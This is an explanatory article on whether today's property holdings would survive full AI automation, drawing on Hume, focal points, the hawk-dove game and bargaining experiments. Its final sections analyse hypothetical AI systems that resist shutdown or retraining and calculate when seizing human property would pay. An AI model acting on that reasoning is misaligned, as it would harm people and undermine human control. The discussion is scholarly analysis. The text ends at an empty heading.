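# Preserving existing property rights through a transition to advanced AI

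## What it means to preserve property through the transition

Preserving property through a transition to advanced AI means carrying today's ownership, or some part of it, into an economy where machines do nearly all the work. Economists, philosophers and people who work on AI disagree about whether this will happen and whether it should. The debate is about holdings, meaning what a person, firm or state owns at a given date: land, shares, money, and claims on others such as loans.

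A property right is a claim over a thing that other people have to respect, because the law requires it and, ultimately, because somebody will use force if they refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) breaks ordinary ownership of a physical object into four parts. The owner may use the thing, and everyone else has a duty not to take it or trespass on it. The owner may also license others, such as dinner guests, to do what would otherwise be trespass, and may transfer the title to someone else. The duty on everyone else matters most here, since it binds strangers who never agreed to it. In the encyclopedia's example, Jennifer owns a steel factory and wants to close it, but her employees occupy the plant to keep it running. She doesn't have to fight them herself, because she can call the police to evict them at public expense. If the police were unwilling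 to come, she would still hold the title, but the employees would control the factory.

Some writers use "property" only for tangible things, while others include anything an owner can transfer, such as bank balances, company shares and patents. The wider usage fits this subject better because so much modern wealth consists of entries in a register. The date of the snapshot matters because owners can transfer what they hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once a society has assigned objects to owners, it needs no further decision about who should have what, because sales, gifts and bequests determine later ownership. Wealth may end up widely spread or concentrated among a few owners, and anyone who dislikes the result has to bring in taxes or welfare as a separate policy.

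The transition is the period in which AI systems go from assisting human work to doing nearly all of it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) describe its end point as "full automation", in which machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Capital, meaning machines, buildings, computers and everything else productive besides labour, is also abundant. They make no claim about when this will happen. People may still work in such an economy, and wages may be high, but producing what people value no longer requires their labour.

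The capital share, the fraction of total income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, matters to owners and even more to people who own little. According to Trammell and Patel, it has mostly moved between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries, with a recent rise to as much as 44 percent in American business outside farming. The standard explanation for this range is that machines need people. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers accumulate, each additional hammer is worth less and labor is worth more. Machines that work without people remove this limit, and the capital share can then climb towards 100 percent. Wages become a tiny fraction of total income, whatever their absolute level, and most of a person's income depends on what she owned beforehand or what others give her. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, or have debts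 larger than their assets.

This prospect set off a public dispute at the turn of 2026. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcast host, forecast in their essay of 29 December 2025 that without heavy redistribution, nearly everything would end up belonging to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, telling well-off people in Silicon Valley to stop worrying about how their wealth will rank. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) examined the essay's two main economic claims, that labour's share will fall to zero and that only a global tax on capital could then contain inequality. He complained that he kept losing track of the parts of the argument. Others thought the debate premature because they saw no reason for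 AI systems to honour human property titles.

### Title, floor and share

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "preserve", which can mean three different things. Preserving title means the owner keeps her legal claim to a particular asset, such as a house or shares. Preserving a floor means her wealth can still buy everything it could before. Preserving her share means she keeps the same fraction of all wealth.

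Suppose three owners hold 70, 25 and 5 units of wealth, for a total of 100. Total wealth then grows a thousandfold, to 100,000 units, while the prices of ordinary goods stay the same. Society has to commit 100 units, or 0.1 percent of the new total, to preserve everyone's original buying power, and the other 99,900 remain available for any use. To preserve everyone's share of total wealth, it has to commit all 100,000.

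Preserving title fixes neither figure, because the outcome depends on what the assets turn out to be worth. Suppose the first owner's 70 units are shares in firms that run on AI, the second's 25 are a house, the third's 5 are cash, and all the growth goes to the firms. The table compares this case with the other two. For the floor, it assumes that society divides the remaining 99,900 units equally, though society could use them in other ways.

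| Owner | Before | Shares kept | Floors kept, the rest split equally | Titles kept, only the firms grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 70,000 | 33,370 | 99,970 |
| Second | 25 | 25,000 | 33,325 | 25 |
| Third | 5 | 5,000 | 33,305 | 5 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For the three owners it starts at about 0.43 and stays there if shares hold. With floors and an equal split, it drops to about 0.0004, although nobody loses any units. With titles alone, although nobody takes anything from anyone, it rises to about 0.67, the maximum for three people.

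An owner can even keep title to her property and still fall below the floor. Trammell and Patel describe the cheap family house as almost uniquely badly placed for automation, since it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy, and the very rich won't want to live in it. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. An owner can also lose title while staying at the floor. Suppose a state takes the first owner's company shares after the growth and pays her 70 units, which would have been full compensation before it. Her floor is intact, but this is still expropriation, the taking of property without the owner's consent and without full compensation.

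Alexander gives figures for the floor in a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 now in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. With that growth, people without savings could stay as well off as they are today if they received 1 percent of wealth. After millionfold growth, 0.0001 percent would be enough. For comparison, he estimates that Americans now redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

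Alexander's arithmetic is fine, but it concerns a minimum standard of living, which is a bigger promise than protecting what people already own. Even perfect protection of existing wealth would give nothing to a worker who owned nothing at the transition. The 1 percent in his calculation is a transfer to her from people who did own something. He also grants that workers in the first industries to automate may have a very bad time before the growth arrives, and that this period may last longer than their savings.

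Not everything gets cheaper as the world gets richer. Alexander pointed out in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, that anything in fixed supply, such as land on Earth or authentic old artworks, would rise sharply in value. Someone with 25 units in a world of 100,000 can buy the same bread and shoes as before, but will be outbid for any house by the sea. A promise to preserve buying power therefore has to specify which goods it covers.

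Separating the three meanings resolves some of the dispute. Alexander means the floor when he writes that going from a six-digit to an eight-digit fortune before the transition buys little more than pride. Trammell and Patel mean shares, and they offer their investment advice expressly to readers who care more about their place in the future distribution than about their absolute budget. Both sides could accept the same forecast. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi also gives priority to the floor. He would happily take a thousand times his present wealth, and an end to ageing, while other people owned galaxies. He reports that Patel would object to that inequality even if everyone else had an income of $10 million a year.

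People still disagree about whether a small share does any harm once the floor is high. thezvi concedes the best-known reason to think it does, that enough wealth turns into political power. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a stranger reason. It responds to the epilogue of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation for handling AI, in which people can trade claims on resources in space for assets on Earth, so that existing fortunes become permanent fortunes in space. The post argues that mansions lose their charm after the first few but years of life may not, and that in the very long run a person's lifespan depends on how much usable energy she controls. The owner of a thousand galaxies would then live roughly a thousand times as long as the owner of one. This argument relies on the large assumption that people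 can live for as long as their energy lasts. If they can, a floor set by the standards of 2026 leaves out most of what is at stake.

### Whether holdings will survive, and whether they should

Whether holdings should survive depends on what people owe one another, not on whether they will survive. Legal ownership of slaves lasted for centuries, though it should not have. An army that drives a farmer off her land may end her ownership permanently, but that doesn't show she had no right to the land.

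The two sides of the 2026 dispute show that whether property rights will last is a separate question from whether large holdings should be left alone. Trammell and Patel assume that private property will last, and want governments to tax it heavily. thezvi thinks it unwise to expect present property rights to last into an age of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but has no moral objection to a few people owning galaxies, provided that everyone else can enjoy a good income in peace. He lists assumptions behind the forecast of endless inequality, including that humans will keep most of the capital, that they will still be able to make sensible decisions about it, and that others will respect claims of unlimited size indefinitely. Rejecting all of these assumptions would not settle whether the holdings were just.

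*contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* warns that if people expect to keep forever whatever they own when AI takes over, they will grab what they can beforehand, take reckless bets and resist any safety measure that delays their gains.

Holdings survive in practice only if three parties comply. The first is the state, which keeps the registers, runs the courts and sends the police, but can also tax a fortune away or decline to defend it. The second is whoever controls the AI systems, whether company executives or officials. Jennifer's police are people who take orders from a government. If machines do the policing, whoever commands the machines decides whether her deed is still enforced. Alexander remarks in the earlier Astral Codex Ten piece that an AI company always has an interest in telling its AI to follow the company, and a government always has an interest in having the AI follow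 the government. He wonders whether anyone is urging the American government to check which of these the developers' written instructions prescribe.

The AI systems are the third party. A government and a company may both want to honour Jennifer's title and still fail to do so if the systems that run and guard the factory act otherwise. She needs all three to comply at the same time.

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of principle for deciding whether holdings should survive. Under a historical principle, whether a distribution is just depends on how people first acquired things and how those things then changed hands. Robert Nozick gave this approach its best-known modern form in 1974. Under an end-state principle, only the pattern of the distribution matters, such as whether everyone has enough or whether everyone has the same.

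Either kind of principle can support preservation, but each supports a different version of it. If the first owner acquired her 70 units honestly, and nobody cheated or robbed anyone while they grew to 99,970, a historical principle lets her keep them all. It also protects the second owner's title to his house, but not the house's price. Someone with an end-state principle that everyone should have enough, who also thinks 5 units is enough, will want floors and won't much mind what happens to the other 99,900. Both defences are also conditional. Nozick accepted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that a state need not respect holdings that could have been acquired justly but in fact were not. Someone with an end-state principle will abandon preservation as soon as another arrangement produces a better pattern.

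Someone could also set both principles aside and still want existing holdings left alone, simply to keep the peace. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume regarded property as a convention, a rule that each party prefers to follow as long as the others do. I leave you your goods because I expect you to leave me mine, and neither of us has to show that we deserved them. On this view, the three owners may do better by starting from the split of 70, 25 and 5 than by fighting over it, even if it is thoroughly unfair.

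## Why existing possession can settle disputes without a fight

Suppose three people own 70, 25 and 5 units, and no court or police force enforces their claims. To avoid a fight, they need a division that each expects the other two to accept. It matters more that all three settle on the same division than which one they choose.

Hume, in *Of the rules, which determine property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), imagines people in much this position. Separated from their old societies, they see that greed is the main obstacle to forming a new one, so they agree that possession must be stable. They still need a rule for who gets what. Hume rejects giving each thing to the person it suits best, because the same thing may suit several people and everyone is partial when judging such cases, so the quarrels would start again. The rule has to protect a miser's goods as firmly as a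 generous man's, even if the miser has no use for them.

Hume's solution is for everyone to keep what he already has, which he calls "the most natural expedient". He reasons that people become attached to things they have long used and can easily live without things they have never had. A farmer will therefore try harder to keep her field than her neighbour will to take it.

In a footnote, Hume suspects that imagination does more than public usefulness to fix the rules of property. He later gives the example of a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard who come into a room, find one bottle each of Rhenish, Burgundy and port, and quarrel over them. An umpire who wants to look impartial will give each man the wine of his own country. That division occurs to everybody, even though nobody has shown that the German deserves the Rhenish or would enjoy it more than the port.

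The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory around such divisions in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He used the term "focal point" for an outcome people converge on because each expects the others to expect it. When he asked 42 people to choose heads or tails and try to match another player, 36 chose heads. He also gave the example of two army commanders who both want to stop advancing without a battle (retold in Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, 2020). A river between them is an obvious place to stop, even if they can't communicate. Stopping there may leave one army with less land, but Schelling thought its commander should do so anyway, because he has no reason to expect his opponent to stop anywhere else.

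Existing possession can settle a dispute without a fight because it is already in place and both sides can see who holds what. Any other division has to be proposed, and every proposal invites a counter-proposal.

Even in a modern country with police, property depends on shared expectations, the economist David Friedman argues in *A Positive Account of Rights* (Cato Unbound, 2010). If my property is mine because the police will arrest a thief, something must make the police do that, something else must make that arrangement hold, and so on. He thinks the chain ends in a Schelling point, his term for a focal point. Each person has imaginary lines around what she believes is hers, and will accept large losses to defend them. In present-day societies, one way to defend them is to sue, which is expensive for both sides.

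It can be rational to spend more on defending something than it is worth, because someone who is known to resist receives fewer demands. Friedman, in a later version of *A Positive Account of Rights*, considers a neighbour who demands a small payment from someone in return for not making trouble for her. Paying may cost her less than resisting, but once she pays she has no obvious place to stop, because there are many other ways to make trouble for her. The neighbour could also try to commit himself to bearing large losses if she refuses, but Friedman answers that she won't believe him.

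### Fighting over a prize of 4

The biologists Maynard Smith and Parker made this argument exact in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976). They wrote about animals, but their arithmetic applies to any two parties who want the same thing. In the hawk-dove game, two players compete for a prize. A player who chooses hawk fights until the opponent retreats or one of them is injured. A player who chooses dove makes a display and retreats if the other fights. In this example, the prize is worth 4 points and an injury takes away 6. The table shows the average result for the player on the left.

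| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize of 4 or losing 6, for an average of −1. A hawk who meets a dove takes the prize. Two doves settle peacefully, and each has an even chance of the prize, for an average of 2.

Suppose first that the players have no relevant way to tell themselves apart. A single hawk among doves gets 4 where they get 2, and a single dove among hawks gets 0 where they get −1, so neither pure population lasts. Let *p* be the fraction of the time that players choose hawk. A hawk then averages −1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*), or 4 − 5*p*, and a dove averages 2 × (1 − *p*), or 2 − 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3, the prize divided by the cost of injury. At that point nobody gains by changing, and everybody averages 2/3. Players fight in four meetings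 out of nine. Two players who meet over a prize of 4 take away only 4/3 between them on average, because the fights destroy the rest.

Now suppose one player in each meeting already has the prize, and both can see which one. They follow the rule that the possessor is ready to fight and the newcomer yields, so no fight ever happens. If everyone is the possessor half the time, each player gets 4 in half of the meetings and 0 in the other half. The average is 2, which is three times what they got without the rule.

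Nobody gains by breaking the rule, either. A player who always fights gets 4 as the possessor, but as a newcomer he meets possessors who fight back and averages −1, for an overall average of 1.5. A player who never fights gets 2 as the possessor, since he and the newcomer both play dove, and 0 as the newcomer, for an average of 1. A lecture table from the University of Maryland gives the general formulas and the rule's usual name, "bourgeois". Biologists call it an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once everyone follows it, no rare alternative can spread.

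Possession settles the dispute here only because both sides can see who has the prize and both act on that. The possessor is no stronger than the newcomer and does not want the prize more. Some people who expect AI systems to respect human property rely on this reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that animals behave like this. Male swallowtail butterflies in California occupy hilltops, where females come to mate, and a strange male who arrives at an occupied hilltop soon leaves. Maynard Smith and Parker report that the biologist Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in darkness on the other days. After two weeks, when each male had been the possessor on his own days, Gilbert released both on the same day, and they fought at length and injured each other.

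Kummer did something similar with hamadryas baboons, a species in which one male keeps one or more females for himself. He left a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. The second male avoided a conflict when Kummer let him in. Kummer later swapped the males' roles, using another female, and again the first arrival kept her. This rules out the explanation that one male was simply stronger. The experiment involved only two males, though, and the first arrival may have had slightly more to gain because he had already spent effort on the female.

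The rule prevents fights when both sides agree on who the possessor is, but the butterflies also show that it can cause a fight when each side thinks it is the possessor. Maynard Smith and Parker point out that rams could settle contests by comparing horns even if horn size were a poor guide to who would win, provided both could judge accurately whose horns were bigger. If they misjudged, each might think its own horns were bigger, and they would fight.

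Hume saw the same difficulty with possession. He says that someone who lands on a small desert island becomes the owner of all of it, but someone who lands on one the size of Great Britain owns only the part he occupies. He also retells an old puzzle about two Greek colonies that sent messengers racing to claim an abandoned city. One messenger, seeing that he would lose, threw his spear into the gates before the other arrived. Hume thought nobody could decide which colony owned the city.

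### The opposite rule is stable too

The opposite rule, in which the newcomer fights and the possessor yields, works just as well. Each player still averages 2, and a player who always fights still gets 1.5. Maynard Smith and Parker found that contests of this kind typically have two stable rules that mirror each other. The hawk-dove game therefore explains why people might follow some rule about possession, but not why that rule would favor the possessor.

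Hume's psychology partly explains why a rule for settling disputes would favour possessors. If people care more about things they already have, a possessor has more to lose than a newcomer has to gain. Maynard Smith and Parker show that, in contests of endurance, a rule favouring the party with more at stake can develop in a population that starts out ignoring the difference in stakes. The opposite rule would be stable once established, but it couldn't develop from that starting point. Robert Sugden, in *The Economics of Rights, Welfare and Cooperation* (1986), connected conventions with focal points, and people may extend a familiar convention to new cases by analogy. In their review, Isoni and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether focal points produce conventions or the reverse.

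More recent modelling casts some doubt on the rule of respecting existing owners. *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022) examines models in which players form a changing network, and finds a tendency towards norms against ownership. Respect for owners is a genuine convention when the resource has a low value, but it rarely develops. It is common when the value is high, but then it no longer depends on convention.

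A rule and its opposite can both be stable, so stability can't show that either is just. An uncomfortable example comes from the *Treatise*, where Hume lists the kinds of things that people treat as theirs because they are attached to something they already own. The list includes "the work of our slaves" alongside the fruit of a garden and the offspring of cattle.

Hume thought the rule of present possession was useful only when a society first forms. After that, he wrote, nothing would be more pernicious than to keep applying it, since it would rule out restitution and every injustice would be "authoriz'd and rewarded". A thief, for example, could keep what he stole. Established societies therefore use other rules, such as first possession, long possession and inheritance. Another rule, accession, gives an owner whatever is closely connected with her property, such as the fruit of her garden.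 Hume limits accession to things that are "inferior" to what she already has. It is hard to call growth "inferior" when it turns 70 units into 99,970.

Hume, in *Of the transference of property by consent*, also concedes that these rules depend heavily on chance and often give people things that don't suit them. Some philosophers still think the approach supports real rights. Lindsay (2021), in *A Defense of Humean Property Theory*, offers it as an alternative to both natural rights and egalitarian theories of distribution. On this view, property rights don't rest on any moral claim older than the institution of property. Someone who accepts this can say that breaking an established convention wrongs the people who relied on it, but that moral argument doesn't follow from the hawk-dove game. Another difficulty is that the same human tendencies that stabilise property also produce conflicting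 convictions about it (Schlicht, 1995). For example, a family that lost its land may be as attached to it as the family that lives there now.

### Stronger newcomers and larger prizes

So far the two players have been equally good at fighting. If the newcomer instead wins a fight with probability *x*, attacking a possessor who is sure to fight brings an average of 4*x* − 6(1 − *x*), or 10*x* − 6, and yielding brings 0. The newcomer does better by attacking when *x* is above 0.6. So the rule can protect a possessor who is slightly weaker than the newcomer, but not one who would lose more than 60 percent of fights. Maynard Smith and Parker derive the same condition for any rule under which the weaker party wins.

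The rule of respecting possession fails even between equals if the prize is worth more than the loss from an injury, because a newcomer with an even chance of winning gains on average by attacking. If the value of the prize rises to 54 and the loss from an injury stays at 6, anyone with more than one chance in ten of winning gains on average by attacking. Larger stakes strengthen possession only if the damage from fighting rises with them. A settlement between equals can also break down later if one side grows stronger.

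*Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* considers animals that differ in how much they value the prize and in how fast fighting wears them down. The animal with the higher ratio of value to rate of wear fights, and the other retreats. A rule that the owner wins may still hold over a range where the contestants are fairly similar, if owners also tend to have the higher ratio.

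### Equal division and the laboratory evidence

The three owners could also split everything equally, a rule nobody would have to explain. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. According to the review by Isoni and colleagues, the average offer is often 40 to 50 percent of the sum, the most common offer is often an even split, and responders often refuse offers below 20 percent. People may choose equality because they like it or because they expect others to choose it, and these experiments can't separate the two reasons.

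In 1992, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested whether players would divide money equally or in proportion to the cards they held. Each player received four random cards from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and any other combination was worthless, so two players who held the aces between them had to pool their cards to earn anything. Each then demanded a sum without talking to the other, and they got their money only if the demands added up to £10 or less. When both held two aces, 95 percent of players demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, a split in proportion to their aces would have been £7.50 and £2.50. Only 12 percent of the players with three aces demanded £7.50, while 52 percent demanded £5 and 24 percent demanded £6. Among players with one ace, 48 percent demanded £5 and 33 percent demanded £2.50.

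The number of aces players held affected how much they demanded, but those with more were reluctant to insist on their full share. This counts against the idea that people will naturally divide a joint gain in proportion to what each contributed. However, the aces were a weak kind of property, because the players had received them by chance a moment earlier and three aces were worth nothing without the fourth.

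Equality also has a weakness, since people have to agree on what to equalise. Roth and Malouf (1979) had pairs divide 100 lottery tickets, with a different cash prize for each player. If one player could win £10 and the other £30, they could take 50 tickets each, or equalise their expected winnings by giving the first player 75 tickets and the second 25. Pairs commonly split the tickets equally when each player knew only his own prize, but often equalised expected winnings when both knew both prizes.

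The closest laboratory model of Hume's argument is a bargaining game. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) showed pairs of players a grid with a base for each player and discs worth various sums of money. Without communicating, each player claimed the discs he wanted. If both claimed the same disc, neither got any money. In some games each player had a disc near his own base, and in others the discs were equally far from both bases. Nearness did not change a disc's value, so it could only help the players guess each other's claims. The table gives the share of the available money that pairs could expect to earn in games with two discs.

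| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | Both discs equally far away |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| £6 and £5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| £8 and £3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| £10 and £1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

So a purely spatial connection between a person and a thing helped strangers avoid a clash, as Hume would have expected. But it helped less as the division became more unequal, and with discs of £10 and £1 the difference was no longer statistically significant. In that game, 66 percent of the players on the left and 52 percent of those on the right claimed the nearer disc, compared with 76 and 78 percent when the discs were worth £6 and £5. The division among the owners of 70, 25 and 5 is closer to the £10 and £1 game than to the £6 and £5 game.

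A follow-up experiment in 2014 let players see each other's claims and revise them for 90 seconds. Players first made sure that no disc went unclaimed, then tried to make the division as equal as they could. Nearness affected who got the larger share only when several divisions were equally good by those standards. Schelling had expected focal points to work in open bargaining too, because any negotiation with a deadline ends in a last moment when nobody can talk, but in this experiment they had only a secondary effect. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, found that cues also had only small effects on coordination when players knew just their own payoffs.

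The penalty for a breach also makes a large difference. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) reports a version with 100 participants and 24 games, in which players lost only the discs that both had claimed, so claiming everything could never leave a player worse off. Between 35 and 63 percent of players claimed everything, depending on the game. In the 2013 version, where a single clash wiped out both players' earnings, hardly anyone in the two-disc games had claimed both discs. The remaining players in the 2025 version still tended to claim nearby discs, enough for nearness to raise average earnings by about 4 percent of the money available. This fits the hawk-dove arithmetic, since many people stop respecting a boundary when they lose nothing by crossing it.

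### How far the results carry

These experiments tested a narrow kind of conflict. Participants in the 2025 study received £7.21 on average, including £5 for turning up. The players were strangers with equal powers, and nobody could injure anyone or take a disc by force. A player whose claim failed lost a few pounds, whereas people may die when someone tries and fails to claim a country or a fortune.

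A small conflict of interest can disrupt a focal point, and raising the stakes doesn't help much within the range tested. Crawford and colleagues (2008) had pairs choose between options labelled X and Y. When either choice paid both players $5, 76 percent chose X. When each option paid a different player $5.10 and the other $5, only 52 percent chose X, and the expected rate of agreement fell from 64 to 38 percent. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) repeated this with payoffs a tenth as large and three times as large. Larger payoffs made the obvious label more popular when the players' interests matched, but not when they conflicted.

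Focal points also depend on what the parties have in common. Jackson and Xing (2014) ran a similar game with Indian and American participants. When the experimenters highlighted one of the unequal options, Indians were more likely than Americans to follow the prompt. Americans responded more strongly when the equal option was highlighted.

The evidence for conflicts with enormous stakes comes from history. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Sugden suggested that the United States stayed out of Hungary during the Soviet invasion of 1956, and the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962, because of a tacit agreement that each would give way in the other's sphere of influence. If he is right, existing possession can settle disputes even at such high stakes. But this is an interpretation after the fact, and it concerns two powers that could each do the other terrible damage.

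## Whether AI systems would respect human property

In the hawk-dove game, the rule of respecting possession failed once a newcomer expected to win more than 60 percent of fights. Advanced AI systems could gain that advantage over human owners. By then they might also be running the courts, banks and police, so human owners would depend on them to protect their property.

Several writers think AI systems might leave human property alone even if they don't care about humans. They might need the laws that protect people for their own protection. They might earn more by trading with people than by robbing them. Or each system might expect that whoever robs humans will rob it next.

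An AI system deciding whether to seize human property would have to consider how others might respond, as well as what it could gain from the owner. If only the system and the owner were involved, the system would gain by seizing the property whenever it was worth more than the resources needed to take it plus whatever the system could gain by trading with the owner instead. More capable systems would find humans easier to overpower and would have less to gain from trading with them, so in this two-party case humans would lose their property soon after AI systems surpassed them.

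### A law that protects both sides

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that people should worry less about the values of future robots and more about sharing a legal system with them. He compares people living among far more capable machines to a retiree choosing a foreign country to live in. She has no skills to sell there and doesn't much mind what the inhabitants believe, but she wants low prices, some company she likes, and courts that protect her savings.

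Hanson wrote *Seek Peace, Not Values* in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that powerful AI with the wrong values would be a disaster for us. Hanson thinks this repeats an old fear of foreigners. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, but we now have trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work between people who look, talk and act differently. The parties have to know what behaviour to expect from each other and be able to translate each other's languages, but they don't otherwise need the same values. He adds that interest rates have long been high and wages are far above subsistence, so modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights are secure in the future.

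The argument depends on that proviso. The retired woman is in a better position than we would be, because she can leave if the country turns against her, and her own government may protest on her behalf.

Law can still restrain the strong under some conditions. In a group of a hundred equally strong agents with no law, any 51 can rob the other 49, and next month a different 51 can rob some of the winners. They would all do better if everyone promised in advance to side with the victim of any attack. A would-be robber would then have to recruit 50 accomplices before anybody reported him, and each one he approached would risk punishment just for listening. If ten agents with no strength joined the group, they would be safe too, as long as the hundred extended the promise to them.

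None of this depends on human kindness or on how weak the ten are, but the number of strong parties does matter. If three AI systems held as much power as everyone else together, they would hardly need to recruit anyone.

It is hard to tell from experience how well law protects property without the help of kindness. Most people wouldn't rob the elderly even if they were sure to get away with it, so the safety of old people's savings is weak evidence that law alone would protect them. The treatment of widely disliked groups, such as criminals or some minorities, is a better test. Majorities have often taken such groups' property, by force or under some legal pretext, though usually not all of it.

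In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson advises making the line between humans and robots less conspicuous. He recommends that they live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both, and that the same institutions settle disputes among robots and disputes between robots and people. A majority of AI systems would then find it awkward to stop enforcing the law for humans while still enforcing it for AI systems. That awkwardness may not be enough, but the other two arguments give the majority a positive reason to keep enforcing the law for humans.

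### Trade worth more than plunder

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein treat humans and AI systems as two players in a game. They assume that the AI systems' goals differ somewhat from their owners', and that the systems are strong enough to have some chance of defeating humans but not strong enough to fight them without risk.

Under present law an AI system is its developer's property. A company whose system shares 40 percent of its goals would rather run one that shares 80 percent, so it has reason to switch the old one off or retrain it. The system has reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals once it is off. If it does resist, the government will side with the company. Each side therefore has reason to strike hard enough that the other can't recover and strike back. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs:

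| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems leave humans alone** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Only the order of the numbers matters. If the other side attacks, attacking brings 1,000 and holding back brings 0. If the other side holds back, attacking brings 5,000 and holding back brings 3,000. Attacking is better either way, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It is harsher than the hawk-dove game, where a player facing a fighter did better to yield. Here yielding to an attacker is the worst result, so a rule about who should yield can't keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might resemble a milder game, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to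 escape.

Threatening AI systems with punishment doesn't help, since they already expect humans to shut them down. Promising not to shut them down helps a little. In a second version of the game, humans can still make AI systems work for them but have to treat them less badly, which moves 1,500 points from humans to AI systems. An AI system now gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, while humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. The result is peaceful but fragile. If a successful attack in the original game had been worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to prevent a rebellion and would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI systems alone.

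AI systems would also have little reason to believe humans' promise. Humans would have to give something up every day to keep it, and they could withdraw it whenever that suited them. This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a promise that it will still have reason to keep after power has shifted. When power is shifting, the side that is stronger now also has a reason to attack before the other catches up.

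Salib and Goldstein propose to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because after a breach there would be no court left to sue in. But courts could enforce small bargains. Suppose a seller values her goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6. If he pays 3, she receives 3 and he gets goods worth 3 more to him than he paid. Without a court, each would do better by keeping both the goods and the money, so neither bothers to bargain, but a court removes that incentive to cheat.

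An AI system might develop a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. If each such exchange yields 3 points for each side, both have 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges, which exceeds the one-time gain of 5,000 from a successful attack, and they can continue to trade. Each side also has a self-interested reason to protect the other's property, since an attack would end the trade.

The calculation leaves out two things. First, mutual attack remains a stable outcome even when trade is possible, because a side that expects the other to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trying to trade. Attacking is no longer always better, but each side should do what it expects the other to do. If trade will eventually be worth 5,001 to each side, it is the better choice only for a player at least 99.9 percent sure that the other will trade. If it will be worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance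 is enough. Salib and Goldstein themselves suggest that law could serve as a focal point for these expectations.

Second, the gain from each exchange may not stay at 3. Suppose AI systems need human work less and less, so that their gain halves after every 500 exchanges. They collect 1,500 points from the first 500, 750 from the next 500, and so on. The total never passes 3,000, so an AI system that foresaw this would do better to attack at the start.

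Salib and Goldstein concede that if humans have nothing to offer, contract rights will do nothing for human safety, and AI systems will again do best by seizing what people own. They think humans could have something to offer for longer than many expect because of comparative advantage, the principle that it can be profitable to hire someone who is worse than you at everything. Suppose an AI system earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs and could clean its laboratory in one hour, while a person would need ten. The system comes out ahead if it hires the person for less than $100 an hour.

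Comparative advantage guarantees that hiring a person makes sense at some wage, but not that she can live on that wage. If a cleaning robot costs 50 cents an hour to run, an AI system won't pay her $100 for the same work. *Seek Peace, Not Values* mentions the example of horses, most of which could no longer earn enough to cover their upkeep after the car arrived, even though they could still pull things.

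People with no useful skills could still sell land or computers. But Salib and Goldstein note that exchanging existing resources creates value only until each resource has gone to whoever can use it best. After that, the gains have to come from labour. A buyer who wants nothing from an owner except their land could also seize it instead of paying.

Evidence from human societies gives some reason to think that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review that counted about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, all of these people had something to sell, and many people may have nothing to sell under full automation.

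### The fear of being next

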